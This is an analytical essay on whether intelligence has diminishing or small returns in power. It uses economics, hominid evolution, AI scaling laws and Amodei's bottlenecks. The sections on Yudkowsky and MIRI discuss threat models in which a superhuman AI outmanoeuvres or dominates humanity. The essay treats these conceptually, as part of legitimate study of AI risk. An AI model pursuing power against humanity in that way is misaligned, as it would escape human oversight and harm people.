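# Diminishing marginal returns and small total returns to intelligence

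## What marginal, average and total returns to intelligence mean

The returns to intelligence are the power that a mind gains by being more intelligent. Intelligence means how well a mind performs cognitive tasks such as learning, reasoning, prediction and planning. Power means the ability to bring about outcomes, including against opposition. The subject comes up mostly in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where people who agree that machines will become much smarter than humans can still disagree about how much those machines could do.

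Diminishing marginal returns means that each further gain in intelligence adds less power than the gain before it. Small total returns means that intelligence confers little power altogether, however much of it a mind has. Neither implies the other. Perhaps the step from chimpanzee to human added an enormous amount of power and the next step of that size will add half as much, which is still enormous. Or perhaps intelligence never counted for much, and humans owe their position to their hands and their numbers. Total returns would then be small whether or not marginal returns diminished.

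People still slide from "diminishing" to "small". One reason is that in ordinary speech "diminishing returns" suggests that something is no longer worth the trouble. Another is that nearly everything we know at first hand about differences in intelligence comes from comparing humans with each other, and humans sit close together on any scale that includes other animals. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Venkatesh Rao complains that clever people overestimate the importance of cleverness "in the grand scheme of things", and offers the sad or unimpressive lives of people with record IQs as an illustration that intelligence has diminishing returns. Those lives are at most evidence about the last few points of IQ, and can't show how much a person gains from having a human mind rather than another animal's.

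*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, sets out a longer version of the inference from diminishing marginal returns to small total returns in order to attack it. According to this argument, most tasks that matter are problems whose difficulty grows explosively with their size. Any agent can therefore solve only small ones, and the best agent can solve ones only slightly larger than its rivals can. Solving a slightly larger problem brings a slightly greater reward, which has small long-term consequences, so the consequences of each AI, and of all AIs together, will be small. The argument gets from how fast difficulty grows to how much AI will matter by assuming that the gains are slight at each step. Branwen grants that the conclusion follows but disputes the premises, partly by pointing at brains. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse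 and doesn't seem eleven times as clever. A human has 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, yet humans still remade the earth.

The opposite mistake is just as common. Some people argue that because humans dominate chimpanzees, a machine smarter than humans will dominate humans. They assume that the next increase in intelligence will bring a large return because a past one did.

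### The paradox of value

Economists had a similar confusion about prices. In a passage of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) reprinted by The Victorian Web, Adam Smith observed that nothing is more useful than water, yet it "will purchase scarce any thing", while a diamond has hardly any use and buys a great deal. Smith used the example only to distinguish two senses of the word "value", and he knew that scarcity affects price. The historian of economics Michael White argued in 2002 that Smith never saw a paradox here. As Conversable Economist's *Thoughts on the Diamond-Water Paradox* (2013) recounts, White found that later writers read the passage as a failed theory of value, and Paul Samuelson's 1948 textbook then made it a standard classroom example.

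But if things are valuable because they are useful, why is the more useful thing so cheap? Three economists found the answer at about the same time in the 1870s. Jevons in Manchester, Carl Menger in Vienna and Léon Walras in Lausanne worked completely independently, according to Econlib's short biography *William Stanley Jevons*.

Jevons's *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) divides a person's daily food into ten equal parts. If he loses one part, he hardly suffers. If he loses a second, he clearly feels the lack, and each further loss hurts more, until he is close to starving. All the food together keeps him alive, a benefit that Jevons was willing to call infinite, but losing a tenth of the food does not reduce that benefit by a tenth. Jevons drew this as a falling curve. Its height at any point is the usefulness of the next small portion, which he called the final degree of utility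 and economists now call marginal utility. The area under the curve is the total utility.

Water works the same way. A quart a day saves a person from dying of thirst, several gallons are useful for cooking and washing, and beyond that more water makes little difference and can become a nuisance. We have so much water that another glass is worth almost nothing, and the price reflects the value of that extra glass. Diamonds are so rare that another one is still worth a lot, although all the diamonds in the world matter less to us than all the water. Water therefore has a higher total value than diamonds but a lower marginal value. Jevons wrote that economists had generally failed to distinguish the two quantities, and that "from this confusion has arisen much perplexity".

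He also noticed that we can know the height of the curve at a point without knowing the area under it. A rich man may keep exact accounts of his income and spending without knowing what he is worth. Much of the evidence about intelligence measures only the height, such as studies of how much ten more IQ points add to a person's income or how much a new AI model adds to a firm's output. Even an excellent measurement of this kind may leave the total unknown.

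### Four kinds of return

To apply this distinction to minds, we can plot intelligence (I) on the horizontal axis of a graph and power (P) on the vertical axis. The curve shows how much power a mind has at each level of intelligence when everything else stays the same, including its tools, its money and the other minds it can call on. We set P to zero where I is zero, so that the curve includes only the power that comes from intelligence.

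The total return is the height of this curve, P(I), which is the difference in power between having that much intelligence and having none. The marginal return is the slope, dP/dI, which is the extra power from a small increase in intelligence. (Jevons plotted the marginal quantity instead, so his total appeared as an area.) The average return is the total divided by the amount of intelligence, P/I. The return over an interval is the difference in power between two minds, P(b) − P(a), such as a chimpanzee and a human.

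Average returns can keep rising long after marginal returns start to fall, because the average falls only where the marginal return is below it. A student who scores 60, then 90, then 80 has averages of 60, 75 and about 77. The third score is lower than the second, but the average still rises because 80 is above 75. In symbols, the slope of the average is (dP/dI − P/I)/I, which is negative only when dP/dI is less than P/I.

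### A worked example

Suppose that power depends on intelligence like this:

P = 1000·I⁴/(I⁴ + 10⁴)

The slope is then 4·10⁷·I³/(I⁴ + 10⁴)². The S-shaped curve is almost flat at first, climbs steeply, and levels off just under 1,000. In this example, an animal has I = 1, a human has I = 10 and a beyond-human mind has I = 100. All these numbers are invented, and are used only to show the difference between marginal, average and total returns.

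| Mind | Intelligence | Total return | Marginal return | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Human | 10 | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Beyond-human mind | 100 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 10 |

The marginal return drops by a factor of 25,000 between the human and the beyond-human mind, while the total return doubles. An observer at I = 100 who tested a little more intelligence would find that it had almost no effect. He would be wrong to conclude that intelligence is unimportant, because all the power he has comes from it.

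Less intelligent observers would make different errors if they extrapolated linearly from their local slope. The animal gains 0.4 per unit of intelligence, so it would forecast a power of 3.7 at the human level, where the true figure is 500. The human gains 100 per unit and would forecast 9,500 at I = 100, where the true figure is 1,000.

Power rises by about 500 from animal to human, and by about 500 again from human to beyond-human. But the first step multiplies power 5,000-fold, while the second only doubles it. Whether the second step is as big as the first depends on what we want to know. If power means diseases cured, the added amount matters and the steps are equal. If it means winning a contest against the less intelligent party, the ratio probably matters more, and then the human faces odds of two to one where the animal faced 5,000 to one. I suspect many disagreements about superhuman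 AI are about whether to compare added amounts or ratios, rather than about the shape of the curve.

The human in this example is already past the point where marginal returns begin to diminish. The slope peaks at 107 at about I = 8.8, where power is 375, and falls to 100 by I = 10. The average return is still rising at I = 10 and peaks at about I = 13.2. On this curve, then, humans have reached diminishing marginal returns but have only half of the power that intelligence can give.

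A threshold is a level of intelligence at which a new kind of ability appears and the curve turns steep, as it does here between the animal and the human. The curve may flatten at the top because of either a ceiling or a bottleneck. A ceiling is the best performance possible at a task, however intelligent the performer. For example, nobody can do better than a draw against perfect play at noughts and crosses. Headroom is the distance from present human performance up to the ceiling. A bottleneck is some other input, such as experiments, time or permission, that limits results when intelligence is plentiful. The difference matters because the whole curve moves up if a bottleneck is eased, whereas a ceiling is fixed.

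### Shape and size are independent

If every value on the S-curve is divided by 1,000, the human has a power of 0.5 and the beyond-human mind has 1. The marginal return still drops by a factor of 25,000 between them, the slope is still steepest at 8.8, and the two curves have the same shape. But every total is now tiny, at least compared with what a mind could get by other means, such as money or allies. Calling returns "small" always implies some comparison of this kind. We therefore can't infer the size of total returns from the fact that marginal returns diminish.

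Nor do falling marginal returns imply a limit. If each unit of intelligence adds half as much power as the unit before, the total can never exceed twice the first gain. If power grows as the logarithm of intelligence, marginal returns also fall forever, yet the total passes any figure one cares to name, given enough intelligence. In the other direction, a curve can bend upwards over the whole range of minds in question and still not amount to much. All four combinations are possible:

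| Marginal return | Total return | Example curve | Power at I = 10 | Power at I = 100 | Marginal return at 10 | Marginal return at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | Large | 100·ln(1 + I) | 240 | 462 | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| Falling | Small | 0.1·ln(1 + I) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.0091 | 0.00099 |
| Rising | Large | I²/10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
| Rising | Small | I²/10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

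Food and water are everyday examples of diminishing marginal returns with a large total return. Skill at noughts and crosses also has diminishing marginal returns, but its total return is small, because a child who learns to block has learned most of the game, and even perfect play can't beat a competent opponent.

Marginal returns can rise even when the total return is small. Suppose a box holds $100, its lock has a four-digit combination, and you get one try. If you know none of the digits, the try is worth a cent on average. Each digit you learn multiplies that value by ten, so the fourth digit adds $90, but the whole combination is worth only $100. If the same lock were on a bank vault, the returns would rise in the same proportions towards a very large total.

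Changing the scale used to measure intelligence can turn rising returns into falling ones, or the reverse, because nothing in nature determines how many units separate a mouse from a monkey. The difference in power between two given minds stays the same whichever scale is used.

### From computing power to intelligence, and from intelligence to power

Many claims about diminishing returns in AI are not about power at all. They concern how much intelligence a developer gets for more computing power, data or research, which is a return on investment in intelligence. Power comes in only at the next link of the chain, where the intelligence achieves something. If C is computing power, the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of its links:

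dP/dC = dP/dI × dI/dC

A low return on computing power can therefore come from either link, and the return on one link can be low while the return on the other is very high.

The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in November 2024, illustrated falling returns on investment with economics textbooks. Someone who has fully absorbed ten good ones and then reads a hundred more will not know ten times as much economics, and probably not twice as much. Sumner expected language models to get similarly diminishing returns from more data, but he still expected AI to transform the economy eventually. Branwen replied in the comments that "the returns have always diminished, right from the start", and that developers had used the measured rate of decline to plan their models. He added that computing in general has the same history, since a browser now uses more computing power to animate a tab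 icon than the moon landings needed, yet computers matter far more to the world than they did then.

A forum post, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, is likewise about the marginal return on "cognitive investment" just beyond the human level, which it predicts will fall steeply. A steep fall would affect how fast AI could improve itself, but it wouldn't determine how much each gain in intelligence would be worth.

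In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the social and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". Altman has an obvious interest in the second claim being true, but the arithmetic is sound. If intelligence is the natural logarithm of computing power, and value is e raised to the level of intelligence, then value is proportional to computing power, because the exponential cancels out the diminishing returns from the logarithm. If value grows faster than exponentially with intelligence, returns to computing power eventually rise.

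### *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*

The clearest recent argument from diminishing returns on computing power comes from three researchers at MIT. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, asked whether companies that can pour ever more money into training will stay ahead of developers who can't. They measured models by their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and took over an empirical law that relates loss L to training computation C:

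L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of computation can bring the loss below 1.7. Doubling C cuts the part of the loss above 1.7 by about a tenth, and halving that part takes nearly 90 times the computation. Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that graphs of such laws can look deceptively like steady progress because both axes are logarithmic.

Then comes a race. A "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training a model, and never more than that. A frontier developer starts with the same $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from better hardware, which multiplies what a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and from better algorithms, which multiply it by 2.8. The meek developer's effective computation therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the frontier developer's 14-fold. Both push their loss down towards the same floor, and the gap between them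 after t years is

A·(3.9^t·C₀)^(−0.155) − A·(14^t·C₀)^(−0.155)

where A is the 1070 of the law and C₀ the computation that the first $1,000 buys. With these values the gap widens for a little over three years, peaks at about 0.2, and is down to about 0.09 after ten years. By then the frontier developer is spending some 340,000 times as much as the meek one.

None of this means that AI is weak. The meek models catch up by becoming nearly as good as the best ones, and Gundlach and colleagues worry that individuals could then gain dangerous capabilities such as bioweapons design. *AI* (2026), a summary for general readers from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, concludes that hardware controls may not be enough and that governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. Such regulation would be hard to justify if intelligence conferred little power.

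The argument has limits even as an account of computing power and intelligence. It covers models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, and its authors are unsure whether it holds for models that train on data they generate themselves or by trial and error, as leading models now do. A tiny difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability, because only a few words in a large collection of text depend on, say, knowing the rules of arithmetic. In competitive games, a small advantage may also decide who wins.

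The assumption that better algorithms help everyone equally also looks doubtful. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained small language models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. At small scales, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while an earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Most of the rest came from advances that help more as the amount of computation grows, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its efficiency advantage over the design it replaced rose from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. If that pattern holds, the meek developer catches up later and more slowly than the formula implies.

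A year later, the same group made a more basic revision. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proved that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, because both developers are approaching the same limit. On measures without one, given some mild conditions on the curve, it closes only if performance grows extraordinarily slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation. The paper's example is two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and cares what share of it is correct. That share can't exceed 100%, so in time she will hardly notice the difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. The other wants the agent to complete the longest possible job at a tolerable error rate, and for him the expensive model keeps its lead.

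Error rates can also be measured in two ways. Going from 99% to 99.9% correct adds less than one point on a test marked out of 100, but it cuts the number of mistakes by a factor of ten. If reliability is measured by the number of such tenfold cuts, it rises linearly with the logarithm of computation, and the frontier developer's lead grows without limit. The right measure depends on the consequences of the mistakes, which are part of the link from intelligence to power and can't be determined from a curve of loss against computation.

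### Definitions that answer the question in advance

Asking how much power intelligence brings requires a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention power. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as a popular definition has it, and power is the ability to bring about outcomes, then the two are nearly the same thing, and the marginal return to intelligence is constant by definition. A general would become more intelligent simply because reinforcements arrived. Saying that a superintelligence could by definition outmanoeuvre humanity therefore doesn't answer a sceptic who wants to know whether a machine that was superb at learning and planning would in fact get its way.

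Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, uses a definition close to this one and sees the problem with it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimization is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes the agent prefers. "Efficient" adds a condition about the computing power used, but the definition still measures output by outcomes. He warns that any such definition is part of his own theory. Someone who asks why fire is hot should not begin by defining fire as the release of phlogiston (a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off), and would be wiser to point at the bright hot stuff coming out of the sticks. He likewise suggests pointing at whatever comes out of brains that can play chess, price bonds and invent guns.

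A definition can also bias the question in the other direction, by giving intelligence a maximum. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes in his newsletter Noahpinion, describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, and past a certain point the ball is round enough. On this definition, humans may not be far below the maximum, though how much a maximally intelligent system could achieve is still an open question. Smith accepts that Chollet may be right but still expects huge gains in productivity from AI, because machines can be copied, work fast and hold vast amounts of data in memory at once.

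Chollet counts speed and memory as advantages other than intelligence. But if intelligence is how well a mind performs cognitive tasks, a machine that finds patterns too diffuse for any human to hold in mind is more intelligent, while making a million copies of it adds minds without making any of them smarter. Two people can therefore agree on everything AI will do and still disagree about whether the returns to intelligence diminish. We can keep the question open by testing intelligence where the performers have equal resources, as in an exam or a chess game with equal clocks, and looking for power in what happens outside the test.

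## The view that intelligence has paid off heavily and will go on doing so

Many people who expect AI to become very powerful argue from human evolution. A few million years ago our ancestors were small-brained apes with no special influence, and natural selection turned them into the species that dominates the earth. Natural selection can't plan ahead, so these people infer that engineers, who can, should get even more out of intelligence. Yudkowsky made the most detailed case for this view in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He mainly wanted to know whether an AI's improvements to its own intelligence would speed up or stall, so most of his evidence concerns how hard it is to produce more intelligence rather than how much power that intelligence brings.

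### The pace of hominid evolution

Yudkowsky argues that the fossils of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) are evidence against the view of some sceptics that each equal step up in intelligence takes many times more effort than the last. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, from *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. If their view held for evolution, the second interval should have been much longer than the first, perhaps ten times as long.

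An obvious objection is that these are only three points on a timeline, and nobody knows whether the two steps between them were equally big. Yudkowsky replies that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly quickening pace, though he admits that this is hard to quantify. Brain size is the easiest to measure, but it can be a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* judges the cow no smarter. Size is probably a better guide within one lineage, but even there, a steady increase in brain size doesn't establish that intelligence rose steadily.

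He also argues from other animals that if progress became much harder as brains improved, the leading species would slow down and the others would nearly catch up. Chimpanzees should have had time to develop a simple language of their own while hominids were developing grammar. Millions of species are poisonous and none dominates the world through poison, yet a single species dominates by thinking. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay, draws the opposite lesson from animals, because crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and apes have all ended up at roughly similar levels despite being on very different branches of the tree of life. It attributes the human exception to culture, and if that is right, our lead is little evidence of how easily brains improve.

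A steady pace could also hide a growing effort. Once hominids lived by their wits, their contests turned on brains far more than contests between scorpions do, so each million years probably brought more selection for intelligence than the last. Steady progress would then mean a falling return per unit of selection. Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure almost certainly rose, but he uses the mathematics of evolution to limit how far returns can have fallen. Suppose a new mutation raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s, in a population of N. Its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and if it does spread, it needs about

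2·ln(N)/s generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% reproductive advantage has a 6% chance of spreading to every member, and takes about 875 generations if it does. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement had brought a smaller advantage than the last, hominid evolution would have slowed to a stop.

This sets a minimum for the number of offspring that each mutation brought, but not for the amount of intelligence it added. Yudkowsky mentions, for example, that if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest, being very slightly cleverer can bring many more children, so evolution can continue quickly while the gains in intelligence shrink. He thinks we should give the hominid record less weight to the extent that this happened. A machine working on protein folding gets no such advantage from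 being only slightly better than its rivals.

Survivorship bias is also a problem, because intelligence may be extremely unlikely to evolve and we would never notice. Planets where it failed to evolve have no one to observe the failure. Yudkowsky's answer draws on earlier work by Robin Hanson and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, only a few people will finish. Those few will have spent about the same time on each lock, however hard it was, since anyone who got stuck ran out of time. By the same logic, very improbable steps in evolution should be spread about evenly over the history of life. Complex cells and multicellular bodies fit this pattern, having taken around a billion years each. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to humans are too short to be such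 a step, so that development was probably not a fluke.

In the terms used above, all of this is about returns on investment in intelligence by natural selection. It could be true even if the extra intelligence had brought our ancestors only a little more food.

### Why brains grew

The argument about brain size comes closer to measuring what intelligence was worth. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, which other organs could use instead. If an extra calorie in the immune system added more surviving offspring than an extra calorie in the brain, selection would favour people with slightly smaller brains and better immune systems. The shift would continue until an extra calorie added as many offspring in one as in the other. So in a species near equilibrium, the marginal return on energy, measured in offspring, should be about the same for every organ.

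Now suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it can do the same thinking on 19% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to the invention of a cheaper light bulb. If your rooms are already as bright as you want, you spend less on lighting. Likewise, if our ancestors could already outwit the average deer, and outwitting it by a wider margin brought no more meat, better wiring would have led to smaller brains. But if you have been sitting in semi-darkness because light was expensive, you may buy so many lamps that your bill goes up. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Hominid brains followed this second pattern and grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so more thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

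Better wiring could also have failed to enlarge the brain because some part of the brain took too many resources to scale up. Yudkowsky illustrates this with hot dogs. Each meal is a sausage and a bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, while the first sausage takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals therefore take 45 + 9 = 54 units. A machine that makes buns without any work would save nine units, but the tenth sausage takes ten, so 54 units would still make only nine meals.

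The deer and the hot dogs concern different links in the chain. With E for the energy spent on the brain, F for fitness (success in leaving offspring) and I for intelligence,

dF/dE = dF/dI × dI/dE

The deer example is about dF/dI, where further thinking stops helping. The hot dog example is about dI/dE, where further brain tissue stops producing much more thinking. Since brains grew, neither derivative can have been close to zero while they were growing.

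In a simple model, brains can grow despite diminishing marginal returns to intelligence, as long as the decline is gentle. Suppose that intelligence is I = a·E, where a is the efficiency of the wiring and E is the energy the brain uses. Suppose also that intelligence adds F(I) to fitness, and that each unit of energy taken from the other organs lowers fitness by a fixed amount c. The best brain size then satisfies a·F′(aE) = c. If F is the square root of intelligence, doubling the efficiency doubles the best brain size and quadruples intelligence, although the marginal return on intelligence halves. If F is the logarithm of intelligence, the best brain size stays the same. It shrinks only if marginal returns fall faster than that. Yudkowsky claims only that returns weren't diminishing sharply. Brains could also have grown because food became easier to get, which would lower c without changing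 the returns to intelligence.

He draws a firmer conclusion from the fact that brains grew only fourfold. This step in intelligence evidently didn't need even a hundredfold increase in hardware, which counts against the argument that each step needs exponentially more. He thinks most of the improvement came from better algorithms.

Evolutionary fitness is how many descendants someone leaves compared with others of their species, which is different from power over the world. One person's fitness can rise only as someone else's falls. If a bigger brain helped mainly because other people had big brains too, everyone may have had to think harder just to keep up. Intelligence can also bring great power but little evolutionary fitness. John von Neumann, by reputation one of the cleverest people who ever lived, contributed to both the atomic bomb and the modern computer, and had one child.

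### Had evolution already reached diminishing returns?

One objection to the claim that intelligence pays off heavily is that human brains stopped growing. Humans depend on intelligence more than any other animal does, so selection should have kept increasing it until a further increase was no longer worth having. On this view, human intelligence has reached the point where returns become poor, and a more intelligent machine should gain little from the difference.

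Yudkowsky concedes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and he infers that there has been no strong selection for bigger brains in very recent history. In a footnote he calls it plausible that returns have levelled off so sharply that better wiring now reduces the brain's total energy use. He adds that this wouldn't mean people were getting stupider, since a more efficient brain can do the same work with less energy. Still, the argument from growing brains is evidence that marginal returns were substantial while brains were growing, not that they are substantial now.

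But selection stops enlarging an organ once further growth would do at least as much harm as good, and for brains the harm may have risen sharply. *The Problem*, a statement by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, attributes the limit to childbirth. The birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking upright, and this limited how large a baby's head could be. A bigger brain also needs more food. If such drawbacks stopped brains from growing, a further increase in intelligence might still have been very valuable, just not enough to outweigh them. AI developers don't face the same drawbacks. MIRI notes that giving an AI ten times as much computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

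I find the childbirth explanation only partly convincing.

Yudkowsky points out that some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survive, and that Neanderthal heads were evidently possible too. So human heads could have been somewhat larger, but selection doesn't seem to have made them so. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* looks for more fundamental limits in physics. Signals take more than 100 times longer to cross an elephant's brain than a honeybee's, and the delay makes the elephant slower and forces it to use brainpower to plan each step. If delays like these stopped our brains from growing, it was because larger brains would have added little intelligence, and more intelligence might have been as useful as ever.

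Another reply is that evolution hadn't finished. If complex language is only 50,000 to 150,000 years old, as some estimates suggest, there has been little time to redesign the brain around it. A mutation with a 3% advantage needs 875 generations to spread, or about 22,000 years at 25 years per generation. Many mutations can spread at once, but where each is useful only after the previous one has become common, there was time for about two to seven in a row. The first species able to build a civilization is also more likely to be just above the minimum intelligence required than near the peak of what is possible, since its slightly less able ancestors built none.

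Evolution may also select for intelligence less strongly than its total benefits would justify. Someone who invents a better trap feeds neighbours who did nothing to help, as well as his own children. Selection acts mainly on his advantage over those neighbours, which leaves out much of the invention's benefit to the group.

New evidence from ancient DNA suggests that selection for intelligence continued into recent millennia. David Reich, a geneticist at Harvard, discussed it in May 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. He and his colleague Ali Akbari studied changes in gene frequencies in Europe and the Middle East. About 98% of the change came from migration, chance and other causes besides adaptation, so they looked for variants that changed in frequency in the same direction in many small populations with little contact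 between them. They found that over the past 10,000 years, selection raised a genetic predictor of cognitive performance by about one standard deviation, mostly between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra intelligence stopped being useful tens of thousands of years ago. It is quite compatible with Yudkowsky's footnote, because brains can become better while using fewer resources. The genes may also have spread for reasons other than their effect on thinking. Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, which describes the nearly 16,000 genomes behind the work, cautions that nobody yet knows what made each gene an advantage in prehistoric times. Advantages can also disappear. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reich describes a variant that raises the risk of severe tuberculosis. It spread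 to a frequency of 9 or 10%, and in the last 3,000 years selection drove it back down, possibly because tuberculosis had become common. Likewise, the returns to intelligence in a Bronze Age town may be a poor guide to the returns today.

### Headroom above the human level

Human thinking has obvious flaws. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Most also fail a simple logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. You have to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, but people tend to choose A and 4, although the 4 can't break the rule. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that a brain with 10¹⁴ processing elements gets this wrong.

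He attributes such failures to what brains are made of and what they evolved for. A neuron fires at most a hundred or so times a second, so a one-second thought can't contain more than about a hundred steps that each depend on the one before, however many neurons work side by side. A computer can run billions of such steps a second. Humans play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and do science with brains mostly adapted to outwitting other humans.

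Natural selection is also limited because it can reach only designs where every intermediate stage is useful. This is why living things almost never have freely rotating wheels, even though wheels are very efficient. Engineers can imagine the finished wheel and work towards it. Yudkowsky sees no reason why improving a mind should suddenly become much harder just above the level evolution happened to reach in humans.

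Yudkowsky rejects the objection that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. The objection starts from the fact that any computer of a certain basic kind can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, and that a person with pencil and paper can do the same. We may therefore already be able to think anything thinkable, and a superhuman mind would only be faster. Yudkowsky replies that someone who can't understand linear algebra could, if immortal and never bored, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape and still not understand it, because carrying out the steps of a thought isn't the same as having the thought. An immortal mouse could in principle do the simulation too.

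This makes a good case that minds can be much better than ours. The improvement would bring the most power where our tools don't already make up for our flaws. Perfect arithmetic adds little for a person who already owns a calculator, but a mind that could follow an argument through a million dependent steps, or see at once what takes a specialist ten years to grasp, would have an advantage that people can't get from existing tools.

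The hominid record can't show whether superhuman thinking leads to power, because it contains no superhuman minds. Yudkowsky relied on an example instead. He wrote that if an AI could work out by thought alone how proteins fold, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon, and with it the means to build almost anything quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has been predicting the structures of most proteins well since 2020. It has become a very useful scientific tool, but nanotechnology of that kind hasn't followed. Yudkowsky was imagining a system with many other superhuman abilities, though, and predicting the shape of a natural protein is much easier than designing a working molecular factory.

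### The argument since 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its online supplement *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* again compares humans with chimpanzees, and puts more weight on brain size than the 2013 paper did. They write that the human brain is basically a larger, slightly upgraded version of the chimpanzee's, three or four times as big, with no special engineering module. Although it grew gradually, a huge gap in ability opened up. They take this as evidence of a threshold and think AI will probably cross one too, though they don't know where it is or whether more size would be enough.

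Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gave a reason to be wary of this emphasis. Evolution can easily change the size of an organ, he argued, so if scaling up an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, human evolution would have taken much less time. AI offers a rough test. According to If Anyone Builds It, leading language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. They became vastly more useful, but GPT-4 did not surpass people the way people surpass chimpanzees. Either size matters less than the comparison with brains suggests, or the models started so far below the human level that even a thousandfold increase wasn't enough.

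Yudkowsky and Soares say that their main argument does not depend on thresholds. It requires only that AIs keep getting better, quickly or slowly, at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. This version allows marginal returns to diminish, as long as the total gains are large enough. But it has the same weakness as Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, because steering the world is already a form of power, and a sceptic may expect AIs to get much better at thinking without getting much better at steering.

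## The view that other inputs and ceilings shrink the value of further intelligence

An AI could become much better at thinking without becoming much more powerful, either because bottlenecks hold it back or because people are already close to the performance ceiling on the tasks that matter. Sceptics about superhuman AI often mention both limits together, although bottlenecks, unlike ceilings, can sometimes be overcome.

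### Amodei's limiting factors

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He did not believe that such a country would transform the world within days, because building hardware and running experiments takes time, but he found it equally implausible that the country would add very little.

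To find the truth in between, he borrowed the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help if it has run out of planes. We should likewise ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, how soon, and what else the task needs.

He listed five things that might hold back a very intelligent system. Processes in the outside world take time. For example, cells take days to grow, and each experiment may depend on the result of the last. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do. Finally, physical laws set limits, such as the speed of light. In the terms used here, slow experiments, missing data and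 human rules are bottlenecks, while chaos and physical law are closer to ceilings.

Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* adds American health care and defence procurement as examples of human bottlenecks. People have had creative ideas for reforming both for decades, but the political will is missing, and it isn't obvious that more intelligence would supply it.

Amodei expects many bottlenecks to ease with time, because intelligence can be used to get round them. An AI might find a way to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals, or help to build a bigger particle accelerator. He thinks returns to intelligence are especially high in biology, where perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of all progress. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of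 the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

From this Amodei guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster, so that biology would advance 50 to 100 years in 5 to 10. He strongly doubts that it could advance 100 years in one, since some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. The evidence for the tenfold figure is thin. CRISPR shows that an important idea can go unnoticed for decades, but we can't tell from such cases how many other discoveries were delayed by the lack of a measurement rather than an idea. The people who make several discoveries may also have the best-funded laboratories, though Amodei argues that successful projects were often small and neglected.

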